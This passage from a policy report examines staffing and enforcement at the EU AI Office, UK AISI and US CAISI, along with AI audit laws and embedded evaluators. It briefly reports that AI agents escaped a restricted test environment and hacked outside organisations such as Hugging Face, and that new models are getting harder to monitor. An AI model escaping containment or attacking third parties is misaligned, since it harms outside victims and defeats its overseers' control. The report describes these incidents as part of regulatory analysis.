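| US CAISI | Enough money for about 40 (estimate) | Not separated | About $15 million (2026) | None over developers | Those that agree to testing |

### Counting the AI Office

Published figures for the AI Office range from 35 to 145, mostly because they count different groups of people. The whole office had more than 140 employees in June 2026, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, citing a written answer from Virkkunen to a member of the European Parliament. A European Commission official later put the total at about 145, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish news article. The Commission counts lawyers, administrative assistants and technology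 specialists in such totals. Many of these people don't supervise developers. The office also represents the Commission in international bodies, commissions research and helps coordinate a network of publicly funded AI computing centres, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026).

Two of the EU AI Office's six units do most of its work on advanced models. One handles regulation and compliance, and the other, the safety unit, examines how developers manage systemic risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Together they have 71 people, about half of the office's staff, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

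According to Virkkunen's answer, the safety unit alone had more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. A few weeks later, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the number at 36. *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, an article on the Croatian site tportal relaying a Politico story, put it at 37. Some people may have left in the meantime, or the official figure may include trainees, seconded experts or posts about to be filled. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion about what the unit can do.

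In the Associated Press story *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, McNeil (2026) wrote that the EU was expanding the AI Office with "an additional 38 people" who would begin monitoring AI companies. These are more likely to be the staff of the existing safety unit, which had almost exactly that many people and was about to gain its enforcement powers. They are less likely to be the roughly 40 contract posts that the Commission has advertised across the safety and compliance units, because Politis reports that those posts should become available during 2027, and the Associated Press story is about a team starting work in August 2026. In either case, it would be wrong to add the 38 to the current 71. If the Commission fills all 40 posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 110 people by the end of 2027.

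The EU AI Office has taken two years to reach the size first announced for it. In May 2024 the Commission said the office would have more than 140 staff when it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). But the Commission already employed only about 60 of them and hoped to fill the other 80 posts by the end of 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Why work at the EU AI Office?*

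| Date | Staff in the whole office |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85 |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 |
| June 2026 | More than 140 |
| August 2026 | About 145 |

The first of these figures comes from *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024), an article by a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act. Voss added that only about 30 of the 85 were working on implementing the Act. The second figure comes from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, which also reported a plan to recruit another 35 people by the end of 2025. That would have brought the office to about 160 people, but it still hasn't reached that number.

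Bertuzzi (November 2025) reported in *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* that the office wanted 53 more people because it was taking on more of the Act's enforcement. It now supervises AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and those inside very large online platforms and search engines. Some of the new recruits will do this work, so even if the office grows by a third, it may not have a third more time for each model report. National authorities can't help with these reports, because the Act gives them no authority over general-purpose models.

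### Britain and the United States

The AI Security Institute had just over 150 people in December 2024, by Voss's count. In August 2025 it employed about 250, of whom about 90 were technical staff. By July 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, according to the annual report of Britain's science and technology department, DSIT (2026). The total of 250 is now more than a year old, and the institute may well have grown since.

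The institute therefore has at least twice as many technical staff as the AI Office's safety unit, and possibly five times as many if only just over half of the unit's staff are technical. It has tested more than 30 advanced models. But it can't fine a developer, demand a document or delay a release, and it depends on agreements with the major developers for access to their models. When asked in April 2026 about compulsory safety assessments, the AI minister said the institute's role was to build evidence about risks and inform government decisions (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

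Those agreements seem to have worked reasonably well. The Next Web reported that the AI Office had trouble getting access to some advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, in the months before August 2026. At the time, the office could only request access. A regulator needs both a legal right to access and experts who can use it. For most of 2025 and 2026, Britain had the larger team of experts, but only the EU had a law.

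CAISI is much smaller than the British institute. Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI work in the 2026 fiscal year, including $10 million for CAISI, according to ARI's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a letter asking Congress for more funding. The think tank IFP puts CAISI's figure at about $15 million because it adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund.

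IFP also estimates that an expert costs the government about $350,000 a year. It assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other running costs. At that rate, $15 million would pay for 43 people and leave nothing for computing power or contractors. CAISI may have a larger team if it pays less or borrows people. ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* reports that CAISI uses guest researchers and works with nonprofits as well as hiring federal employees. CAISI has seventeen tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan.

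The administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The same request would cut total funding for the laboratories of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, from $844 million to $729 million. Like the British institute, CAISI can't compel developers to do anything. The Commerce Department describes it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research.

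American states also enforce their own laws on advanced AI, partly through agencies set up for other purposes. In California, developers report serious safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties. New York's law provides for an office inside the Department of Financial Services. Most employees of such agencies work on other things, such as wildfires or insurance companies, so an agency's total headcount doesn't show how many people it has for AI.

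### Why hiring takes so long

Pay is the most obvious obstacle to hiring. AI Office posts advertised in 2025 paid between $55,000 and $120,000, according to Transformer, and EU staff pay little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, pointed out that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector. But technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, said that the Commission's rigid pay scales leave little room to offer more.

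Candidates must also be EU citizens, and there is pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Baneth doubted that any formal rule requires this and thought it was more likely an unstated political wish. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said there are very few European AI experts and that those in demand often move to the United States for higher pay. Many others live in cities such as London and Paris and would have to move to Brussels.

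Recruitment then takes several months. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said that some applicants accept other jobs while they wait. The office probably loses its best candidates most often, since they are the most likely to have another offer.

The senior posts took longest to fill. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, so the head of the AI Office also ran the unit. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an experienced official who had worked on telecoms policy and roaming charges. According to tportal, he has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety. That need not be a problem if he can get things done in the Commission and can rely on experts such as Simon Möller, who came from Google and leads the unit's work on AI safety. The post of lead scientific adviser was still vacant in the autumn of 2025,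 although applications had closed in December 2024. By August 2026 the office had a chief scientific adviser, the Oxford professor Alessandro Abate.

The AI Office has also lost staff. Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as an outside contractor, joined the Commission in early 2025 and has since left. At least two other staff members moved to the British institute in 2025, although the AI Office had earlier recruited Friederike Grosse-Holz from the institute.

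The British government set up its institute to avoid most of these problems. It can pay more than ordinary civil service rates and hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that the institute was free of much of the usual bureaucracy. It hired quickly from the start. CFG's *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent not familiar faces* reports that in under three months the institute had recruited people with a combined 50 years of experience at leading AI companies. Its initial funding was £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's budget.

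Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because a British civil servant on an enhanced salary still earns far less than a researcher at a leading AI company. Faster recruitment and looser nationality rules would cost the EU little. But the comparison makes Britain look somewhat better than it should, because London already has a large AI industry, and some researchers who enjoy designing tests may not want a job reviewing companies' filings. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank that works on EU AI policy, wants the Commission to offer secure contracts as well as competitive pay. The roughly 40 posts the Commission has advertised for 2027 are contract positions.

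American officials face much the same competition for experts. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that people who can test AI models can easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He wanted talented people to join CAISI for "tours of duty", or limited periods in government.

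Such tours suit building tests better than reviewing filings. A visiting engineer could build a test in a year, and IFP expects many tests to last for years before they need major updates. But reviewers gradually learn how a particular developer runs its tests, and they take that knowledge with them when they leave.

### Where the staffing targets come from

Several people have proposed much larger teams, with targets that look similar but cover different groups of staff.

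| Target | What it covers | Current level | Reasoning given |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 200 people by the end of 2025 (Voss) | Safety and compliance units | 71 | Comparison with other teams |
| At least 160 people by 2030 (Pour Demain) | Supervision of general-purpose models | At most 71 | Current plans fall short of the work ahead |
| More than 150 people (Dagens PS) | Supervision of the most powerful models | About 35 | None |
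| $84 million a year (IFP) | CAISI | About $15 million | Cost of each task |

Voss based his figure of 200 people on two other teams. Virkkunen had promised that the team enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, would grow to 200 people by the end of 2025, and Voss wanted the same for AI. He also pointed out that the British institute already had more than 150 people and no law to enforce. These comparisons show that a European government can assemble a team of that size, but not that supervising AI developers takes 200 people, because the online platform team supervises different companies and the British institute spends much of its time on research.

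Pour Demain's target of 160 is harder to assess because Christoph gives no calculation for it, reporting only Pour Demain's conclusion that the AI Office's planned staff and budget look inadequate. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts have since asked the Commission for the same number in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item.

Under the earlier workload estimate for twelve developers, a regulator with some time to spare would need about 38 reviewers to read every filing, or 125 to read every filing and rerun its tests. An office also needs managers, lawyers and people to deal with incidents, so the target of 160 people is about right for a regulator that routinely repeats developers' tests. If it repeated them for only one filing in five, it would need about 55 reviewers, and 160 people in total would be generous. The target may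 therefore be reasonable only for quite demanding supervision, and it could turn out much too low if many more models cross the compute threshold by 2030.

Dagens PS gives the figure "more than 150" beside an estimate of the safety unit's current size by Théophile Touzet, an AI researcher. The article doesn't explain the basis for the figure, so it adds little to the case for 160.

IFP's estimate is the most useful of the four because it is based on CAISI's tasks. Its researchers listed those tasks, asked people at leading evaluation organisations about them, estimated the staff each would need and added the cost of computing, contractors and support staff. The four main areas of work come to $52 million. If all of that went on staff at $350,000 per person, it would pay for about 150 people. Nearly half of the money is for developing tests and standards, and about a quarter is for running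 tests and monitoring the field.

Readers can change any line of the estimate they disagree with. IFP also gives a version costing $26 million, in which CAISI would run basic evaluations and leave many secondary tasks undone. The difference between $26 million and $84 million depends on how much the government wants CAISI to do, which can't be worked out from a staffing formula. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind a bill to establish CAISI in law, thinks it will need close to $100 million a year. His bill provides $20 million. He proposed an amendment to raise this to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI would need.

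Several of these figures fall between 150 and 200, but they are not independent, so their agreement is weak evidence that the range is right. Voss used the British institute as a benchmark, and IFP compared its staffing estimates with it. IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to this work as Britain does. That figure is a poor guide to what CAISI needs, because testing a model takes no more people in a country with a bigger budget.

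The safety unit also has about 36 to 40 people, less than half of the 100 that the Code's chairs recommended. That is close to the 38 reviewers needed to read everything without repeating any tests, but some of the staff must be managers, lawyers or administrators, and the unit has other duties. It probably can't read every filing closely and on time, let alone check many of the results itself.

### Staff per developer

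AI regulators have far fewer staff than bank supervisors, but not necessarily fewer for each firm they supervise. Haldane and Madouros counted 18,500 American bank regulators, which is 500 times the staff of the AI Office's safety unit but only about three per bank. If the safety unit has 37 people and supervises ten developers, it has nearly four per developer.

| Developers with systemic-risk duties | Safety unit staff per developer (37 people) |
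|---|---|
| 5 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 3.7 |
| 15 | 2.5 |

The average American bank, however, is a small local lender, and a company such as OpenAI or Google is more like one of the biggest banks. Supervisors assign far more than three people to each of those. Suppose that one of them has a dedicated team of 40. To match that for ten developers, the safety unit would need 400 people, about eleven times its current staff. For five developers, it would need 200. The gap is still serious but far smaller than the totals suggest, and a government could close much of it by hiring a few hundred people.

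The compliance unit deals with more companies. If the safety unit has 37 of the 71 people, the compliance unit has 34. The trade site Forkast reports that the AI Office sent requests for information to more than 30 providers of general-purpose models in August 2026. This means there is roughly one compliance official per provider, and these officials also handle other parts of the Act.

Dividing staff by developers is also slightly misleading, because the safety unit doesn't have to split into ten teams of four. The same biosecurity specialist can read the relevant part of every developer's model report. A unit supervising one developer would still need specialists in every major risk and engineers who have run evaluations, but each additional developer would require fewer new people than the first.

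A small unit depends heavily on a few individuals. If three of its staff can judge a biological evaluation and one leaves, it loses a third of its capacity in that field. Judging by the Commission's recent record, finding a replacement could take many months.

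## What the EU AI Office did in its first months of enforcement

The AI Office's safety unit had 38 people on 2 August 2026, when the office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models. By early December the office had sent developers at least two rounds of questions, but the Commission had not announced any model evaluations, formal proceedings or fines under these powers.

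### What each power takes to use

The Commission has four main powers over developers, which it exercises through the AI Office. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, lists them in roughly the order the office would use them. Each requires a different mix of staff.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Main work for staff |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Demand documents and answers | Asking precise questions and judging the replies |
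| Model evaluation | Get access to a model and test it | Arranging secure access, building tests, analysing results |
| Corrective measures | Order a developer to reduce a risk or, in serious cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Showing that the risk is real and that the remedy would reduce it |
| Fine | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Proving the breach, answering objections, defending the decision in court |

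An information request takes the least work to send. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, a deadline and the possible fines. A lawyer can write most of this, but a specialist is needed to identify which records would show, for example, whether a test environment was secure.

According to Mondaq, the maximum fine for ignoring a request is 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, the same as for other breaches, whereas Christoph gives 1 per cent or €7.5 million. Mondaq's figure matches Article 101 of the Act, which lists refused requests alongside other breaches. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 per cent of turnover would be more than €9 billion.

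Evaluations need much more preparation. By May 2026, when access was still voluntary, OpenAI had offered access to one cybersecurity model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had not led to access to Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission can now require access, but it also needs somewhere safe to run the tests. In September it was working on its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It had also planned to spend about €9 million on outside technical help, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*.

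A regulation that came into force on 10 August, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines. It covers how developers must provide access and how the Commission selects independent experts. Before the Commission can impose a fine, the developer can see the file and respond in writing to the preliminary findings. Lawyers would run that stage, but if the developer disputed a test result, the engineers who ran the test would have to help answer.

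National authorities and the scientific panel can both bring problems to the Commission, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models, as the European Commission explains in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Officials can learn things this way that no developer would put in a filing, but they have to read every message to find out which ones matter.

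### The August requests

The AI Office most likely sent its first formal requests on Monday 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers and is well placed to know, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported on 26 August that the requests had gone out. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published that weekend, quoted in Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

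One set of requests went to developers of the most advanced models, about ten of them by TVN24's count. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes the questions, based on an interview Virkkunen gave to Euractiv. The office asked:

- how developers protect their models and the buildings and equipment that house them, including against theft by people or by other AI systems
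- what access they give outside evaluators, and what they do about the evaluators' safety recommendations
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

Virkkunen later said the security questions covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*).

The other set of requests concerned copyright and training data. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the content used to train it, following a template from the Commission. According to Mondaq, these requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary and had not taken part in the office's informal talks. Boursorama and Borak instead give "more than 30" as the total for both sets. The companies had to supply the summaries and explain how they comply with EU copyright law.

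Anyone can check whether a company's website has a summary of its training data. In January 2026, months before the office had enforcement powers, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* noted that leading commercial developers had given only broad descriptions of their data. The check takes some judgment, because the summary must be "sufficiently detailed" and an official must decide whether a vague one counts. The official also needs the model's release date, since models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. But an administrator with the template and a list of release dates could do most of the work.

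The answers about security are far harder to judge. A developer could give an honest and complete reply that it tests its models in an isolated environment with no route to the internet, and still be wrong. In July, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI presumably thought that environment was secure. Only someone who knows how such environments fail is likely to notice this kind of error in a developer's reply.

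Even for the missing summaries, the office began by asking a question rather than imposing a penalty, although the duty to publish them had applied to new models for a year. American banks that fell below a capital threshold automatically lost the right to pay dividends. The AI Act has no equivalent rule, so officials still have to decide how to respond to a publicly visible breach.

### Replies and further questions

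The Commission has not published its requests or their deadlines. By 11 October it was reviewing replies, according to the news site Arab48. On 9 November Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that all the companies asked about safety had replied and the office was analysing their answers, DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports.

The Commission did not name the companies it first wrote to. Virkkunen had told Euractiv that the Commission left some developers out because it had been in close dialogue with them. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's account of that report, both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient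 and sent formal requests.

On 6 November the office sent the two companies more specific questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Four weeks earlier, the scientific panel had held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents and monitoring, so the office had expert advice available when it wrote these questions.

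Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked a full picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. More reviewers would not help the office with incidents that the developer hasn't noticed. It would need better monitoring inside the company or evidence from the victims.

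She also said that requests always come first and that an investigation may follow. So when Euronews wrote that the EU was "investigating", it probably meant these inquiries, not formal proceedings that could end in a fine.

### Whether the office has been too slow

Before the office had any powers, some of its critics had asked it to move fast. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI risk organisation, said that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She wanted the office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models, because it had so few people. SaferAI and others wrote to the Commission that the regime's credibility depended on using penalties where appropriate, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

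By autumn, Voss, the German MEP who had called for a team of 200, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-changing field. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports his comments and summarises a New York Times article of 27 September by Adam Satariano and Cecilia Kang, based on more than 20 interviews. The reporters found that a shortage of staff and money had hampered enforcement and that the office was still building the technical knowledge it needed. They also said that worries about European competitiveness had slowed the Act down.

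In November several think tanks, two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. They pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves, so they wanted the EU to be able to check those claims, for example on evaluation results and the computing power used in training.

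The Commission argues that talking to developers first is a better way to find out what they are doing. In its published guidance, it calls "technical compliance dialogues" the office's preferred first tool, with formal powers to follow if the dialogues do not resolve a concern, according to WSGR Data Advisor. Mätzler describes the approach before August as very cooperative, and thinks the August requests showed that the office now expected developers to have prepared.

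Dialogue suits a small office because an engineer who spots a weak test can ask the developer to repeat it the same week, while formal proceedings would occupy lawyers and engineers for months. It works less well if a developer gives partial answers and the office keeps asking. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, so a firm in contact with its regulator isn't necessarily fixing its problems. Outsiders also can't judge how well private talks are going. The only result made public is that OpenAI and Anthropic provided insufficient documents, which suggests that voluntary cooperation fell short but also that the office was willing to go further when it did.

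### Limits that more staff would not remove

The law may explain some of the caution. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and both companies' agents attacked outsiders during tests. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the Act therefore does not cover the incidents, but Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48. A developer would have a weaker claim to the exemption if the model it was testing was already on sale, so the exemption may apply to some incidents and not others. Engineers can establish which model escaped and how, but the Commission's lawyers, and perhaps eventually a court, will have to decide whether the exemption applies.

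The exemption is only a partial explanation, because the office can still scrutinize a released model. It can ask how the developer guards the model against theft or monitors its use, and it can test the model itself.

Fining an American developer would also be politically risky. When the Commission fined Google €890 million in July under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. The fine shows that the Commission will sometimes take that risk. But the New York Times reported that the Commission's leaders had not decided whether to toughen AI regulation, given the economic and geopolitical risks if other countries did not follow. The Democrats have since won both chambers of Congress, but it is too early to know whether that will make it easier for the Commission to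 fine an American developer.

The AI Office is short of staff, and the Commission has asked for 38 more posts for its enforcement work in the 2027 budget. These posts, rather than the existing safety unit, may be the "additional 38 people" in the Associated Press story. The office's work is also still growing, since it has shared responsibility with national authorities since 2 December for enforcing a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

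Still, the time the office has taken so far is weak evidence that it can't cope. A reviewer who spends 1,200 hours a year on reviews has 100 hours a month, so if each of ten replies took 100 hours to analyse, ten reviewers, or perhaps half of the safety unit's technical staff, would need a month. When Virkkunen spoke on 9 November, the office had been reading replies for at least four weeks, which would be normal even for a well-staffed regulator. The lack of fines after four months is also unsurprising, given the steps that must come first.

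A more worrying sign would be if, by the summer of 2027, the office was still asking about incidents in the news but had neither tested a model nor questioned anything in the August replies. That would suggest it can react to events but lacks the staff to review what developers send it. Lawyers and administrators can do most of the work on the missing training-data summaries, and the exemption for testing doesn't apply to models already on the market. If many of the 30 companies still have no summary by then and none has been penalized, a shortage of technical staff will be a poor explanation.

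## Using auditors, developers' own staff and software to do the checking

A regulator that can't hire enough reviewers can have others do some of the reviewing. Illinois and California have passed laws on outside AI auditors, and Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. Other regulators have long relied on firms' own engineers, on software, or on industry fees that pay for extra staff. Most of these approaches reduce officials' reviewing work, but officials must then check the people or software doing it.

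### The American audit laws

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require a third-party audit of the largest AI developers, meaning a check by a body that is neither the developer nor the regulator, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. From 2028 each must hire an auditor every year.

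The auditor must have experience working with people who understand the safety of advanced models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see everything it reasonably needs, although the developer may require it to read the documents on the premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's section on safety frameworks, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls.

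The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and it sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. If officials ask for the report, the developer may redact that copy too, so they may struggle to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. A developer that skips the audit or fails to follow its own framework can be fined up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

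This law saves the state a lot of work, since the Attorney General gets a list of deviations that auditors have found. But *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the audits measure companies against their own standards. If a developer's framework promises that two employees will spend a week trying to get around the safeguards, the developer passes as long as they do it. The state would still need an expert to judge whether a week is long enough, and the law doesn't provide one.

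California passed two laws in September 2026, neither of which requires developers to undergo an audit. The first, whose text is in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets up a public register of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the internal controls that AI companies need to comply with state law. Registration requires no exam. An auditor pays a fee, lists any qualifications, describes its services in up to 500 words and submits its standard procedure.

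Auditors on the register may not check their own work or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the developer in the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for a year after the audit. The final version only bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. The audit report goes to the developer, and the state may investigate an auditor if someone complains.

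The second law, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to write criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Using one is voluntary. Under an earlier draft, courts would have presumed that developers of certified models had taken reasonable care. The final law lets courts treat an audit only as relevant evidence. That gives developers less reason to hire one of these organisations, but it also reduces the damage a bad audit can do.

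The state agency told the California Senate Appropriations Committee that an earlier version of the register would cost between $5 million and $10 million a year for a website, administrators, complaints and enforcement (*AB 1405* analysis, 2025). The upper figure equals what Congress gave CAISI for 2026, and it would not pay for anyone to read a model report. With verification organisations, the agency needs fewer administrators but better ones, because someone there has to decide whether an applicant's test methods are any good. The same would be true under a federal discussion draft described by DLA Piper (2026), which would have the government license and oversee verification organisations and require large developers to hire one.

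### What happened when auditors stopped working for the firms they audited

Both states' laws let developers choose and pay their own auditors. The best evidence on why this matters comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where a 1996 court order led to yearly pollution audits of many factories. Each factory hired its own auditor, who measured its emissions and reported to the state regulator.

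Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They randomly chose 233 of 473 plants for it. These plants could no longer pick their auditor. The researchers assigned one at random, paid a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent engineers from local colleges to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. The other 240 plants carried on as before.

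Auditors under the old system often underreported pollution. They reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates, when 59 per cent actually did, and an implausible number of their readings fell just below the limit. Across the pollutants measured, 29 per cent of readings in the comparison group falsely showed that a plant was compliant. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to file such a false reading, which implies a rate of roughly 6 per cent.

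Some auditors worked under both systems. They reported more honestly at plants the researchers had assigned them to than at plants that had hired them, so they evidently knew how to measure pollution. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as closure, for extreme cases.

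| | Gujarat experiment | Illinois | California's register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Researchers, at random | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays | A central pool, at a fixed rate | The developer | The developer |
| Who repeats the auditor's work | College engineers, for a sample | No provision | No provision |
| Who gets the full report | The regulator | The developer | The developer |

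The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. An American legislature that adopted only the easiest of them, perhaps a central fund, might not get the same result.

### What the regulator would still have to staff

To copy the Gujarat system, a regulator has to assign the auditors, hold the money that pays them, repeat some of their work and punish the firms that fail. Assigning and paying auditors is clerical work. Repeating their work takes experts, and without these checks an auditor who is paid a fixed fee could do very little.

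Going by the earlier workload estimate, using auditors could cut the number of reviewers a regulator needs by very roughly two-thirds, from 44 to 16. Of the 44, 30 read filings and 14 reran tests for one filing in five. If auditors did all the reading, the regulator would still need the 14, and perhaps two more to read the auditors' reports, assuming 60 reports at 40 hours each. Most of the remaining 16 would be people who can run an evaluation, whom governments find the hardest to hire. A regulator could contract out the repeat tests too, as the researchers did with the colleges, provided it used different people from the auditors.

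Checking an AI auditor would also be harder than checking a pollution auditor. Two competent teams that measure the same chimney in the same week should get similar numbers, but two that test the same AI model may get quite different scores because one is better at bringing out the model's abilities. A large gap would justify asking questions, but it would not prove that the auditor had lied. With very few auditors to choose from, assigning them at random would also make little difference.

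### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators working inside AI companies should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the Reuters article that quotes both statements, cites two people familiar with the talks who said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said that it was not asking to approve the full text of reports, only to redact confidential information.

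Ten days later Anthropic let in the first team, six METR employees. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may criticise those redactions in public as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels do narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish.

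UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the way supervisors station inspectors permanently in the biggest banks. Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, thought the comparison worked against Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argued that METR's six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the internal documents. He is probably right that they will miss things. But the AI Office's safety unit has only about four people per developer if it supervises ten, and METR's six can see far more than an official who reads filings in Brussels.

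METR has also shown that it will criticise a company that gives it access. In a review published in May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. The reviewers considered a staff survey cited in the report weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed. An official who has read the review knows which questions to ask Anthropic without having to find the flaw first.

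METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August report on 20 October and 5 November, roughly two to three months after the report came out. A regulator that waited for such a review would often be acting on a model that had already been on sale for some time.

Anthropic's other main evaluator has a more obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. A harsh report from Faculty could cost Accenture much more than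 the evaluation fee, which is a stronger reason for leniency than the Gujarat auditors had. Nonprofits that pay their own way avoid this problem, though they still need the company's consent for access.

A regulator can't plan its staffing around these evaluations while they remain voluntary. Companies choose the evaluators, who have no duty to report their findings to the regulator or investigate its concerns. A law could give the regulator the right to set some of the questions and read the unredacted answers, but its officials would then need enough expertise to ask good questions.

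### Whether there are enough auditors

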